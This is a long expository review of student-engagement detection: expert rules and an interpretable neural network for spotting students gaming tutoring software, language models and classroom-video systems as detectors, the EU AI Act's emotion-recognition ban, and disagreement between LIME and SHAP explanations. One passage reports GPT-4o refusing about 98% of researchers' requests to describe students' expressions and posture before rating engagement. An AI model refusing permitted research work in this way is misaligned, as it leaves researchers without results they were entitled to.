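The comparison also leaves out large, unconstrained neural networks, the kind of model people usually have in mind when they worry about giving up accuracy for transparency. Pinto and Paquette plan to remove their constraints one at a time and measure the effect, which would help fill this gap.

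### A mismatch between the test sets

Pinto and Paquette tested on 2,170 clips, about 430 fewer than a quarter of the 10,397 in the full data set. They describe their test set as the same quarter of the data used to test the expert rules, but for simplicity they kept only clips with exactly five actions, which make up 85% of the total.

The filter removed the clips in which students worked fastest, since a clip has more than five actions only when the first five took less than 20 seconds. The expert associated very short pauses with guessing, so these clips may have been more likely to show gaming. If the original test set had the average share of gaming, it contained about 177 gaming clips, and the network's scores imply about 135 in the smaller set. That leaves about 42 among the 430 removed clips, or about 10%, compared with 6% among those that remained.

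The published scores for the expert rules seem to come from the full set. Kappa depends on precision, recall and how common gaming is. With the rules' precision of 0.307 and recall of 0.528, kappa would be 0.331 on the full set, where 6.8% of clips are gaming, and 0.336 on the reduced set, where 6.2% are. The published kappa is 0.330, which fits only the full set.

The network's 0.319 and the rules' 0.330 are therefore scores on overlapping but different test sets. It is hard to guess which model the filter helped, because a longer clip gives a pattern more chances to match, both correctly and by accident. The 0.011 difference is too small to matter in any case, so "about equal" is a fair description. Running the 13 rules on the 2,170 clips would settle the comparison and take very little work.

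### How the constrained network works

Pinto and Paquette wanted a neural network whose contents would look like the expert's patterns. They used a convolutional network, which slides small grids of numbers, called filters, along its input. Their network starts with 2,048 filters, each with a column for each of three consecutive actions and a row for each feature, such as "similar answer" or "help request".

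In an ordinary network the numbers in a filter can take any value, and a further layer of learned weights decides how much each filter counts. Nobody can read a pattern off a column containing 0.37 and −1.2. Pinto and Paquette wanted every number to end up at 1, meaning that the feature must be present, or at 0, meaning that it doesn't matter. They got there by adding penalties to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

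L = L_BCE + γ1 L_bin + γ2 L_min + γ3 L_sub + γ4 L_poss

L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong prediction, which grows steeply when the network is confident and mistaken. The γ values set the strength of the other four terms, which apply only to the filters:

- L_bin = Σ |W² − W|, summed over every weight W. It is zero when a weight is exactly 0 or 1. A weight of 0.9 costs 0.09 and a weight of 0.5 costs 0.25, so training pushes weights towards the two ends.
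- L_min = Σ ReLU(r^(a − w) − b), summed over each action in each filter. Here w is the number of conditions the filter places on that action, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The developers tune r, a and b. The penalty rises with w only if r is below 1. With r = 0.5, a = 3 and b = 1, three conditions cost nothing, four cost 1, five cost 3 and six cost 7.
- L_sub = ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of action types the filter requires at one point. A student's action is a help request, a right answer or a wrong answer, so a filter that demands two of these at once can never match.
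- L_poss = Σ min(H², A²), where H is the average weight on features that occur only with help requests and A is the average weight on features that occur only with answers. The smaller of the two is zero as long as the filter leaves one group alone, so this term also discourages impossible combinations.

The next part of the design makes a filter count only when it matches completely. Suppose the expert's five-condition pattern were a filter. The network slides it along the clip and keeps the position where the most conditions hold. If four hold there, the network divides four by the number of conditions, following Pinto and Paquette's formal description, and gets z = 4/5 = 0.8. A complete match gives z = 1.

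It then calculates a = σ(t(z − β)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, t controls how steep the curve is, and β is close to 1, typically 0.99. If t were 500, a complete match would score about 0.99 and the four-out-of-five match practically zero. Finally, the network combines all its filters' scores, giving nearly all the weight to the highest, and raises a flag if the output is 0.5 or more.

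The S-curve does the same job as a plain if-then test but has enough slope for training. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and an if-then test, though simpler, jumps from no to yes without any slope to follow.

The network's AUC is 0.847, but if it gave only yes-or-no answers, its recall and false-alarm rate would imply an AUC of about 0.68. The difference must come from scores below the threshold, which presumably reflect how closely a clip matched some pattern. So the patterns fully explain why the network flagged a clip, but they explain less completely why it ranked one unflagged clip above another.

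### Fifty eras of training

Training all this at once didn't work, so Pinto and Paquette gave the network a second, conventional output layer for the early stages and gradually shifted the emphasis from that layer to the matching layer. They also phased in the penalties one by one. Forcing the weights towards 0 and 1 too early left them stuck, and introducing exact matching too late made it hard for the network to find patterns that ever matched.

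Even then, learning stopped after a while. Through experiments, they traced the problem to the combination of exact matching and the push towards 0 and 1. As a workaround, they trained in 50 "eras" of 200 passes through the data each. After each era they saved the filters, then put fresh random ones in place of any that were empty or for which fewer than 30% of matches were really gaming.

This produced 102,400 filters, many of them duplicates carried over from era to era. Pinto and Paquette kept the 25,981 with precision above 0.3, of which only 1,359 were distinct. They then dropped any pattern that was a narrower version of another, since the broader one would match the same clips, which left 210. From these they kept the 132 with the highest precision on the training clips, a number they chose using kappa scores on a separate validation set.

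So the finished detector is itself a list of if-then rules, and the neural network is the method that found them.

Pinto and Paquette's results table suggests that the patterns overfit to some extent, meaning that they picked up quirks of the training clips, although the researchers think the test score shows otherwise. Kappa was 0.541 on the training clips, 0.380 on the validation clips and 0.319 on the test clips, and precision fell from 0.499 to 0.324. Kappa for the expert rules also fell on new clips, but less, from 0.430 to 0.330.

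### Whether 132 patterns are still readable

The network learned none of the expert's 13 patterns. Pinto and Paquette measured how many grid cells would have to change to turn a learned pattern into an expert one, and the average was 13.5. Only three pairs were close, differing by 3 or 5 cells.

Much of that distance is due to size. The learned patterns have 12 conditions on average and the expert's have about 5, so even a learned pattern that contained a whole expert pattern would be about seven changes away. The averages also imply that a typical learned pattern shares only about two conditions with a typical expert pattern, so size doesn't explain all of the distance.

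The L_min penalty should have prevented the extra length, and Pinto and Paquette suspect that their constraints were too restrictive and trapped the training in poor solutions. Longer patterns match fewer clips, which explains why the network had slightly better precision but worse recall than the rules, and why ten times as many patterns did not improve kappa.

Whether a person can read the result depends on what they want to know. A teacher who wants to know why the network flagged a particular student needs only the pattern that matched. Pinto and Paquette give an example of how a pattern could read in plain English, in which the student searched for the final hint, made a wrong guess that was not a repeat of an earlier attempt, and then repeated that guess without reading the error message. This is clear, but the example is shorter than most. A 12-condition pattern has about four conditions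 per action, which is still manageable for one flag.

Questions about the whole model are much harder to answer. To explain why a student was *not* flagged, the teacher would have to check that none of the network's 132 patterns matched. Those patterns contain about 1,580 conditions in total, compared with 66 in the expert's 13 patterns. The expert's list fits on a page, and a teacher could learn it in an afternoon. The network's list is closer to the regression with five hundred features, which is readable in principle but impractical to check.

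The model is also awkward to correct. The learned patterns include 13 pairs that differ in only two cells. Because Pinto and Paquette had already removed the narrower versions of broader patterns, the two patterns in each pair must be the same except that one condition replaces another. If a teacher objects to one pattern and deletes it, the other may still flag many of the same students.

No study has established how many rules make a list unreadable, and looking for a single number is probably a mistake. For this dataset, the expert's list is clearly the better choice because it is about as accurate as the network's and roughly 24 times shorter. The network's advantage is that nobody has to write the patterns, but it still needs the expert's features, and Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that such features won't exist in many settings.

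### The simulation tests

Pinto and Paquette planned to test the explanations by forward and counterfactual simulation. Pinto (2024) had outlined the design in a talk. Experts and non-experts would both take part, and the analysis would cover their accuracy, agreement with one another and the differences between the groups.

In *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, Pinto (2025) reports tests in which education researchers could use the model's explanations to predict its outputs accurately and identify how to change them, whether or not they knew much about machine learning. Most systems described as interpretable lack such evidence.

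The result supports intelligibility more than faithfulness, which the design already guaranteed for flags. It also concerns researchers, who are more used to reading formal patterns than most teachers are. The difficulty of a simulation test depends on how much of the model each question involves. A sample question in the 2024 talk asked which pattern a gaming clip matched. Someone choosing among a few patterns could do well on that question without being able to work with all 132.

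Pinto also interviewed an expert on gaming, who judged most of the learned patterns to be valid signs of gaming even though they were missing from the original 13. If that holds up, the network found patterns that an expert recognises but did not think to mention. However, two out of three flags on the test clips did not match the labels. Either the patterns are less valid than they sound or the original labels missed some gaming, and one interview isn't enough to tell which.

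### Moving the rules to other software

Building a detector for each new program is slow because experts must first label thousands of clips. Paquette and colleagues therefore applied the 13 rules and three hybrids trained on the algebra data, unchanged, to two other maths programs.

The first was a scatterplot lesson from a sister product for middle schools, with similar hints and error messages. Two other experts had each coded about 600 clips from it. The second was ASSISTments, a web-based tutor in which students enter only a final answer and see the intermediate steps if they get it wrong. De Carvalho coded 1,063 ASSISTments clips. One sample had the same mix of clip lengths as normal use, and the other left out very short clips, where gaming is unlikely.

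| Model | Algebra | Scatterplots (clips where both experts agreed) | ASSISTments, normal mix | ASSISTments, both samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.330 | 0.483 | 0.228 | 0.256 |
| Hybrid using mostly patterns | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| Hybrid using counts of constituents | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.124 | 0.173 |
| Hybrid combining the two | 0.457 | 0.438 | 0.121 | 0.235 |

All figures are kappas. The hybrids' algebra figures come from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. They are not comparable with the rules' held-out score. The combined hybrid has the same design as the one that scored 0.376 in the earlier table.

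The rules did better on scatterplots than they had on algebra, and better than any hybrid. They agreed more closely with two experts who had no part in writing them than with the one who did. The published counts give a kappa of roughly 0.65 between those two experts, which is noticeably higher than the rules' agreement with them.

Every model did worse on ASSISTments, as one would expect in a program with different loopholes. The rules' performance dropped least on the normal mix of clips, and Paquette and colleagues suggest that machine learning may have fitted the hybrids too closely to the algebra program. The evidence for this is thin, because the normal sample contained only 18 gaming clips and the agreed scatterplot clips only 19. On both ASSISTments samples combined, the rules and the best hybrid performed almost equally well.

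The AUC results also soften the conclusion. In the normal ASSISTments sample, the combined hybrid had a kappa of 0.121 but an AUC of 0.892, which means it ranked the clips very well but its threshold for gaming was in the wrong place. A developer could fix much of that by labelling a modest number of clips and moving the threshold. The rules have no threshold to adjust, which is an advantage for a school that installs a detector and can't label any clips.

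Pinto and Paquette cite this study as showing that the expert rules generalised better than "the ML model". But all its machine-learned models were hybrids built from the expert's own constituents, so it doesn't show how well the early model, or an opaque one, would have generalised. Two detectors designed for ASSISTments had kappas of 0.181 in 2006 and 0.370 in 2013. The borrowed rules scored between the two and needed no labelled ASSISTments clips to work.

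Levin, Baker and colleagues note in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* that tutoring systems often change their interfaces, assessment methods and log formats, and ask whether detectors can still be trusted a decade later. If a detector uses written rules, a developer can at least see which conditions depend on a feature that has changed.

### Language models as detectors

A large language model can read a text replay without any training on gaming, so it might avoid the labelling problem. *Can GPT Detect Gaming the System in Text Replays?* (Maier and Baker, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ASSISTments clips that Paquette and colleagues had used. The prompt included a definition of gaming and six labelled examples. Some versions added ten of the expert's patterns or an instruction to explain the answer.

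The best GPT result was a kappa of 0.171, from GPT-3.5 with the patterns and no explanation. GPT-4 did no better than 0.13. The expert rules, transferred from the algebra program, had reached 0.256 on this data. The best GPT-3.5 run caught 36 of the 59 gaming clips but wrongly flagged about 198 others, so about 85% of its flags were false alarms.

When GPT-3.5 was not asked for an explanation, supplying the written patterns raised its kappa from 0.087 to 0.171. Asking for an explanation as well lowered it to 0.112. That should worry anyone who hopes to get transparency by asking a language model for its reasons, although GPT-4's kappa fell much less.

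Both models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Maier and Baker suggest trying models that are better at complex reasoning, and think the problem may be that GPT's training data contained little that looks like a text replay. In the published comparisons, language models have not outperformed the 13 rules.

Work on related tasks suggests that language models and ordinary machine learning have different strengths. Downes (2025), summarising a test on logs from an educational game, reports that ordinary machine learning detected struggle better than GPT-4o when the struggle followed measurable patterns such as long pauses, and that combining the two worked well. Language models have a clearer role when students write sentences. In *LLM-Based Approaches for Detecting Gaming the System in Self-Explanation*, Zhang (2025) looked for gaming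 in the written answers of students playing a maths game. Prompting a language model worked less well than using sentence embeddings, which turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Those numbers are very hard to interpret, and the written rules don't help with free text.

The more recent *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* still defines gaming by rapid guessing and heavy use of hints, the behaviour that de Carvalho's patterns describe. *ClickSight* (2026) is more ambitious. It gives a language model the definition of a learning strategy and a log of clicks, and the model judges whether the student followed the strategy and cites the actions that support its judgement. A teacher could check that the cited actions occurred, but the paper warns that this doesn't make the evidence sufficient, because the model may have left out other relevant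 actions. This problem doesn't arise for a flag based on the 13 patterns, because one complete match is enough.

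## Reading engagement from classroom video

Tutoring software keeps a log, and an expert can list the patterns in it that look like gaming. Most lessons leave no log, so developers who want to measure engagement in them usually start with a camera. Nobody can write a useful rule about raw video, because each second contains millions of pixel colour values, and no single value means anything to a teacher. Almost every video system therefore uses neural networks for at least part of the work.

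### From a face to a score

Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, built a typical system at a secondary school in Germany. They filmed 47 classes with 128 students over a month and a half. They analyzed 15 students who were clearly visible in several recordings, seven in grade 8 and eight in grade 12, and used only the parts of lessons in which the teacher led the whole class.

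One program finds the faces in the picture, and another compares them with reference images to identify each student. The system then cuts the recording into one-second pieces and passes each face through two neural networks. The networks were trained on other datasets, one to estimate head direction and the other to recognise seven facial expressions, such as happy, angry and neutral. The system discards their predictions and keeps the 2,048 numbers that each network computes just before it makes its prediction, which summarise the face. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which of these numbers go with low, medium or high engagement.

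Head pose serves as a proxy for attention and facial expression as a proxy for emotion, but there is no proxy for thinking. The expression network was also correct on only 58% of its own test images.

The 2,048 numbers don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, so a teacher could not learn from them that a student had scored low because, for example, she looked down for 40 seconds. Earlier systems measured interpretable features, such as gaze direction or the movement of particular facial muscles. But in the classroom recordings, the cameras were two to ten metres from the students, and a standard tool for these measurements could process only 30 to 40% of a student's face images with high confidence. Sümer and colleagues gave up interpretable features to avoid losing most of their data.

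Two raters labeled each student's engagement by moving a joystick as they watched, from −2 for disturbing the lesson to +2 for highly engaged. They agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.77 out of 1. The researchers counted scores up to 0.35 as low, 0.35 to 0.65 as medium and anything higher as high. The medium band covers only 0.3 points of a four-point scale, so a slight movement of the joystick could take a student from low to high. Even so, 52% of the seconds in grade 12 fell in that band.

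### Fifteen students, each tested as a stranger

The researchers tested the system on one student at a time, after training it on the others in the same grade. The best classifier using a single network reached an AUC of 0.62 in grade 8 and 0.72 in grade 12. Head pose worked slightly better than expression in grade 8 and much better in grade 12.

These averages obscure poor detection of low engagement. In grade 12, a classifier using head pose recognised only 10% of the seconds that the raters had marked as low, and it labelled 46% of them as high. The published rates also imply that only about 15% of the seconds it flagged as low were rated low, while picking seconds at random would have been right 10% of the time.

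Giving the classifier 60 labelled seconds from each new student raised the AUC by 0.084 on average, and the share of low-engagement seconds it recognised rose from 10% to 19%. An expert needs only a few minutes to label that much video. The gain suggests that disengagement looks different from one student to the next, which limits how well any model can recognise it in a student who wasn't in the training data.

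The joystick scale itself has better support. Goldberg, Sümer and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive or Not?*, tried it on recordings of three university lessons with 52 students. Trained observers' ratings correlated with the students' own reports of cognitive engagement, involvement and interest, and predicted scores on a later knowledge test. A model that used gaze, head pose and facial expression estimated the ratings well, and adding a measure of how closely each student's behaviour matched their neighbours' improved its estimates.

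### Systems from 2026

In *Context Matters*, Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe a system that divides a two-minute video of one student into three-second pieces. A model trained on short example clips gives each piece one of 13 labels, such as "writing", "listening" or "playing with a mobile phone". A language model then uses the list of actions, together with what most classmates were doing at the time, to classify the student as engaged or not.

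The test used 455 clips of 11 college students in three engineering lectures. Experts had marked 400 clips as engaged and 55 as disengaged. The main result is a weighted F1 of 0.88, but labeling every clip engaged would score 0.82. The system found about 29 of the 55 disengaged clips, and about half of the clips it flagged as disengaged were false alarms. Its kappa works out to roughly 0.45.

The researchers also tested the system on eight new students in a different class, where it found 65% of the disengaged clips and 84% of its flags were correct. Most of the improvement comes from the makeup of the class, where 35% of the clips were disengaged, compared with 12% before. The system wrongly flagged about 7% of the engaged clips in both tests. That consistency is more encouraging than the higher score, although one extra lecture is little evidence.

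A stronger general-purpose model did not transfer as well. When Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the purpose-trained model for naming actions, the weighted F1 fell from 0.86 in the original course to 0.72 in the new class, where 38% of the engaged clips set off false alarms.

*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used the DIPSER recordings of 57 students, combining face images with heart rate and movement data from smartwatches. For students held out of training, the predictions were off by an average of 0.28 on a five-point attention scale. How good that is depends on how much the experts' labels vary. Adding the smartwatch data improved predictions only modestly over video alone.

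The researchers also tried to make errors more equal between men and women and between age groups by penalizing gaps during training. The gaps shrank for the students used for tuning, but not reliably for new ones. The small sample may explain this, since only about 18 of the 57 students were male, an estimate from software that guessed gender from faces. The same software classified about 95% of the students as white, so the researchers could not check for differences by ethnicity.

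Vision-language models, which take images and text together, can be asked to rate engagement without being trained for the task. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested five of them on 300 webcam clips of individual students from the DAiSEE dataset. None scored above about 0.10 on a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones, while a model trained on the dataset has reached 0.37. The five models saw only one still frame from each ten-second clip, so they could not detect a student's attention drifting. They were also fairly old, GPT-4o among them, and current models may do better.

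GPT-4o refused about 98% of requests to describe a student's expression and posture before rating the student. The researchers counted each refusal as "engaged", so the model's 36% accuracy is meaningless.

The best kappa on 1,168 pictures of whole classrooms was about 0.60. Goyal and colleagues conclude that scoring a room is more feasible than scoring a student, but the way they made the labels explains part of the difference. They computed each classroom's score from what its students were visibly doing, with 0 for using a phone, 2 for reading or writing and 3 for raising a hand. GPT-4o's best prompt listed the same behaviours and scores, and it raised the model's kappa from 0.15 to 0.58. The model had to recognise raised hands and phones, which is useful, but the result doesn't show that it could judge whether a class was engaged. The pictures were also unlike most lessons, since more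 than half were in the top category, which requires at least three-quarters of the labelled students to have a hand up.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One model, CLIP, got 14% of the classroom pictures right with one set of descriptions and 67% with another. A teacher using such a tool couldn't tell which kind of prompt the developer had chosen.

### Making part of the system readable

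A video system can still be partly readable. The system of Abdelkawy and colleagues produces a readable list of a student's actions as its middle step. The list might show that a student wrote on a tablet for 20 seconds and then listened for 45, which a teacher could check against the video. A student could also dispute an entry, for example by explaining that they were using their phone as a calculator. The steps before and after the list are opaque, since one network identifies the actions and another estimates engagement from the list.

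The verdict can be wrong even when the list is correct. When people wrote the lists by hand, the F1 for disengaged clips rose from 0.52 to only 0.68. The lists recorded some students as writing when they were doodling on their tablets, and others as listening when they were daydreaming.

In *Context Matters*, the order of the actions mattered more than the behaviour of classmates. Giving the language model only the total time spent on each action cut the F1 for disengaged clips from 0.52 to 0.39, while removing the information about classmates cut it to 0.51. This is weak support for the title's claim, but the idea is sensible, and lectures may be the wrong place to test it because everyone is supposed to be doing the same thing.

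*Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (Platt, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows instructors a language model's account of student attention. The system reduces each student to a skeleton of 25 body points and an estimated gaze target, deletes the video frames, and gives the coordinates to the model. Instructors see timelines, maps of where students looked, and written summaries that cite particular frames as evidence. Because the system deletes those frames, instructors can't check the evidence unless they kept a copy of the recording.

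The model often misjudged engagement. For example, it treated students who looked to the left as distracted when they may have been looking at a second screen. The researchers had no accuracy figures yet and were preparing a comparison with about 15 human evaluators. Deleting the video protects students' privacy less than it seems to, because skeleton data can also identify people. Platt and colleagues cite other researchers who identified people from such data 68% of the time.

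Hur, Palaguachi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Considering Exploration, Interpretation, and Confirmation During Data Analysis*, gave the computer the narrower task of finding the moments when a teacher visited a group of students, rather than scoring engagement. They had 15 videos, each about 90 minutes long, of high-school maths lessons by three teachers.

OpenPose, the program that locates the bodies, is opaque, but the detector built on it is a simple rule. Teachers usually stand and students usually sit, so the rule flags a teacher's visit when one head is well above the others and close to the group for at least ten seconds. Across 21 groups, it flagged 317 visits, lasting 33 seconds on average.

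The researchers then checked one group from each teacher by hand and found 20 real interactions, 11 of which the detector had also found. Because the rule is readable, they could explain most of the nine misses. In three, the teacher was outside the area drawn around the group, and in four the teacher was crouching or hidden. A researcher who studied only the flagged clips would see too little of the teachers who crouch beside their students, and those teachers may be the ones talking with students most closely.

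The detector's false alarms are harder to judge. A coder found the teacher near the group in 49% of a sample of clips, but the sample mixed clips from before, during and after the flagged visits, so that figure isn't the share of correct flags. The detector also flagged some moments when a teacher was sitting with a group while everyone watched a student present at the front.

Hur and colleagues classify their study as computer-led in both finding moments and interpreting them, because statistical tests and a language model did most of the interpretation. They present the version in which a researcher studies all 317 clips closely as a thought experiment, but it seems the better design to me. The clips add up to less than three hours, compared with more than 30 hours to watch every group for a whole lesson, and a wrong flag would waste half a minute of a researcher's time instead of giving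 a student a bad score.

### The case for using cameras

Human observation is slow and expensive. The 15 German students produced about 16 hours of usable video, so two raters needed more than 30 hours to label it once. Sümer and colleagues also rule out hiring untrained people online, because raters need training and sharing videos of children raises ethical problems. A person in the room can watch only a few students closely, while a camera covers most of the class for the whole lesson. Fragkiadakis and colleagues' system takes about 51 milliseconds per prediction on a powerful graphics processor, so it could score about 20 students per second even one at a time.

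The savings are most convincing in research on teaching, where nobody acts on a single student's score. Sümer and colleagues want to use their system for such research and for teacher training. They would delete the video and store only group totals. They strongly oppose monitoring real classrooms, for ethical reasons and because nobody knows how it would affect students' motivation and learning.

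Group totals protect privacy, but they don't correct a weak model's errors. With the grade 12 error rates, the classifier would report about 7% of seconds as low when the true figure was 10%, and the total would be that close only because false alarms offset most of the misses. If the true figure doubled to 20%, with the extra seconds coming from the medium category, the classifier would still report about 7%, so a researcher comparing two such lessons would miss a large difference between them.

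### What European law forbids

In the European Union, even an accurate system might be illegal. As Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25*, it covers both providers of such systems and the organisations that deploy them, so a school cannot leave compliance to its supplier.

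The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). EPALE, the EU's platform for adult learning, summarises the Commission's concern that the technology can be intrusive and discriminatory and can affect privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the imbalance of power as the main reason the ban applies specifically to work and education. Pupils, for example, can hardly leave a lesson to avoid a camera.

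Whether attention counts as an emotion is less obvious. The Act's preamble lists examples such as happiness, anger and satisfaction, but not attention. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression or gesture, unless somebody uses it to infer an emotion. But *Prohibited practices*, from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of what Article 5(1)(f) forbids. A court could decide otherwise, but a school that installed attention-scoring cameras would take a considerable risk.

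Engagement has several parts, and their legal status differs. A system that infers boredom or interest from faces falls within the ban, and the expression network in the German study would be hard to defend in everyday school use. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. It defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements, so a detector that finds gaming in a log of answers and hint requests is probably outside the ban.

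The ban depends on what a system is for, so a readable model is not exempt. Suppose a decision tree learned from video that a student who frowns for more than ten seconds is frustrated. Any teacher could understand the rule, but a school in the EU could not use it. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but that exclusion would rarely apply here because a camera system needs a trained model to recognise the frown. The ban would not cover the detector that looks for a standing teacher, even though it contains an opaque network, because it does not infer anyone's feelings.

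Systems outside the ban may still be high-risk, meaning they are legal but come with strict duties. The Act's list for education covers admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. An engagement score that counted towards a grade would probably be high-risk even if it came from log data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, emotion recognition outside the ban is also high-risk.

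Providers of high-risk systems must explain how to interpret the output and disclose the system's accuracy and limits. People overseeing a system must be able to understand those limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. The delay would not affect the ban, which is already in force.

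Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI in education*, a report by a Commission-funded expert group, that the Act does not explicitly require AI to be explainable. It refers instead to transparency, human oversight and a person's right to an explanation of individual decisions. A school could in principle meet these duties with an opaque model, good documentation and well-trained staff. Bellas and colleagues add that teachers should be able to tell students and parents why they use a particular tool. They also warn against ruling out complex models too early, because researchers are still improving methods for explaining them.

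## Explaining an opaque model after the fact

A school that wants the accuracy of an opaque model can add an explainer, a program that produces post-hoc explanations. Researchers in education mostly use LIME or SHAP, which produce feature scores that a dashboard can display as a bar chart. Most studies that test these explainers use models that predict whether a student will pass a course, but the models' inputs are the usual signs of behavioural engagement, such as quiz attempts and viewing time.

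### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It imitates the opaque model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for students very similar to the one in question. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, describe five steps:

1. Choose the student whose prediction needs explaining.
2. Create artificial students by slightly changing that student's feature values.
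3. Give each artificial student a weight, which is larger the closer they are to the real one.
4. Run the artificial students through the opaque model, and train a readable model, such as a linear regression, to reproduce its predictions.
5. Use the readable model to explain the real student's prediction.

Suppose a neural network gives a student a 40% chance of passing. In the regression on the artificial students, each extra quiz attempt raises the prediction by three percentage points and each extra video by one. These two slopes are the explanation. They hold only near this student, and might be very different for someone who has already attempted every quiz. The person running LIME also chooses the maximum number of features the regression may use, which is ten by default.

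### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's prediction among its input features, using a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

Suppose a model predicts the probability of passing from two features, quizzes and videos. The prediction is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.7 with quizzes only, 0.6 with videos only and 0.9 with both. Adding quizzes first raises the prediction by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, while adding them after videos raises it by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9. SHAP averages the two gains and credits quizzes with 0.25. Videos add 0.1 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so their credit is 0.15. The credits add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. Together, the two features raise the prediction by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate gains, and SHAP splits that extra 0.1 equally between them.

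With 110 features there are about 10³³ combinations, so nobody calculates the credits exactly. *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022), an earlier study from the same research group, describes KernelSHAP, the shortcut that Swamy and colleagues used. It samples some of the combinations and uses a single trained model throughout. To "remove" a feature, it replaces the student's value with a random one from the rest of the data. This can produce impossible students, such as one who never opened a video but spent six hours watching them. The credits then depend partly on how the network responds to such students.

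### Two accounts of the same network

Swamy and colleagues used data from nine courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to test whether LIME and SHAP agree. Seven were open online courses and two were flipped courses, in which students watch lectures and answer quizzes online before class. Enrolment ranged from 170 to 5,643 and pass rates from 5% to 71%.

The researchers used click logs to calculate 110 features for every student in every week, including the number of different problems attempted and how early the student opened a quiz. They trained a separate neural network for each course to predict who would pass. Explaining every prediction would have taken too long, so they chose 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. They sampled evenly across the network's predicted probabilities to include both correct and incorrect predictions made with confidence. Then they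 averaged each explainer's feature scores over weeks and students to rank the features for each course.

They compared the rankings in two ways:

- Jaccard similarity compares the ten most important features on each list. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If two top-ten lists share four features, the similarity is 4/16, or 0.25.
- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the features. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

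Neither measure showed strong agreement between LIME and SHAP. The top-ten lists from one explainer for different courses were more alike than the lists from the two explainers for the same course. *Evaluating the Explainers* had also found, with five explainers and five online courses, that results clustered by explainer instead of by course, although two versions of SHAP agreed closely with each other.

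A teacher would notice the difference between LIME's and SHAP's explanations. For a flipped programming course, LIME gave most weight to how students played videos in the last weeks, while SHAP spread small scores over videos, quizzes and regular study. In two other courses, SHAP treated attempting many different problems as a sign of failing, while LIME treated it as neutral or as a sign of passing. LIME also counted opening quizzes early in a student's favour, while SHAP counted it against them. A teacher who saw both explanations wouldn't know whether to encourage students to try more problems.

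### What the teachers chose

Swamy and colleagues had no known correct explanation to check against, so they interviewed 26 university teachers. They treated the first five interviews as a pilot and analysed the other 21. All 21 teachers taught technical subjects, and the researchers had recruited largely through their own networks, so the group probably found the charts easier to read than most schoolteachers would.

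Each teacher considered one pair of courses. Before seeing any explanation, they picked the features they thought best indicated passing and failing. Then they saw three bar charts for each course, with green bars for signs of passing and red bars for signs of failing. One chart came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers had corrupted the third by switching features in another explainer's output from signs of passing to signs of failing. They presented all three as the output of state-of-the-art methods, under neutral labels that they shuffled between courses.

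The paper gives the choices as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of teachers:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped | 8 (80%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Programming, online | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 (55%) | 0 | 5 (45%) |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 (82%) | 2 (18%) |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 12 |

Ten teachers judged the two programming courses, and the other 11 judged the last two. They picked the corrupted chart in 12 of 42 choices, compared with about 14 expected from random guessing. As a group, the teachers therefore showed almost no ability to detect it.

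The teachers' choices weren't random within a course, though. Eight of ten chose SHAP for the flipped course and nine of 11 chose LIME for geomatics, so something about those charts evidently looked right to them. But only three of the 21 chose the same method for both of their courses, when about seven would have done so by guessing. The labels changed, so teachers couldn't follow a method by name, and no method looked reliably better to them from one course to the next.

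Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers chose whichever explanation best confirmed what they already believed. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The features that teachers had picked beforehand matched their chosen explanation in only about 26% of cases, and the paper gives no comparable figure for the explanations they rejected. The interviewers had also asked which explanation the teachers agreed with most, so it was reasonable for teachers to compare the charts with their own opinions. The interviews do show that those opinions were a poor test of accuracy. A teacher who trusts a chart because it confirms a belief will trust a wrong chart as readily as a right one, so that trust is not calibrated to the chart's accuracy.

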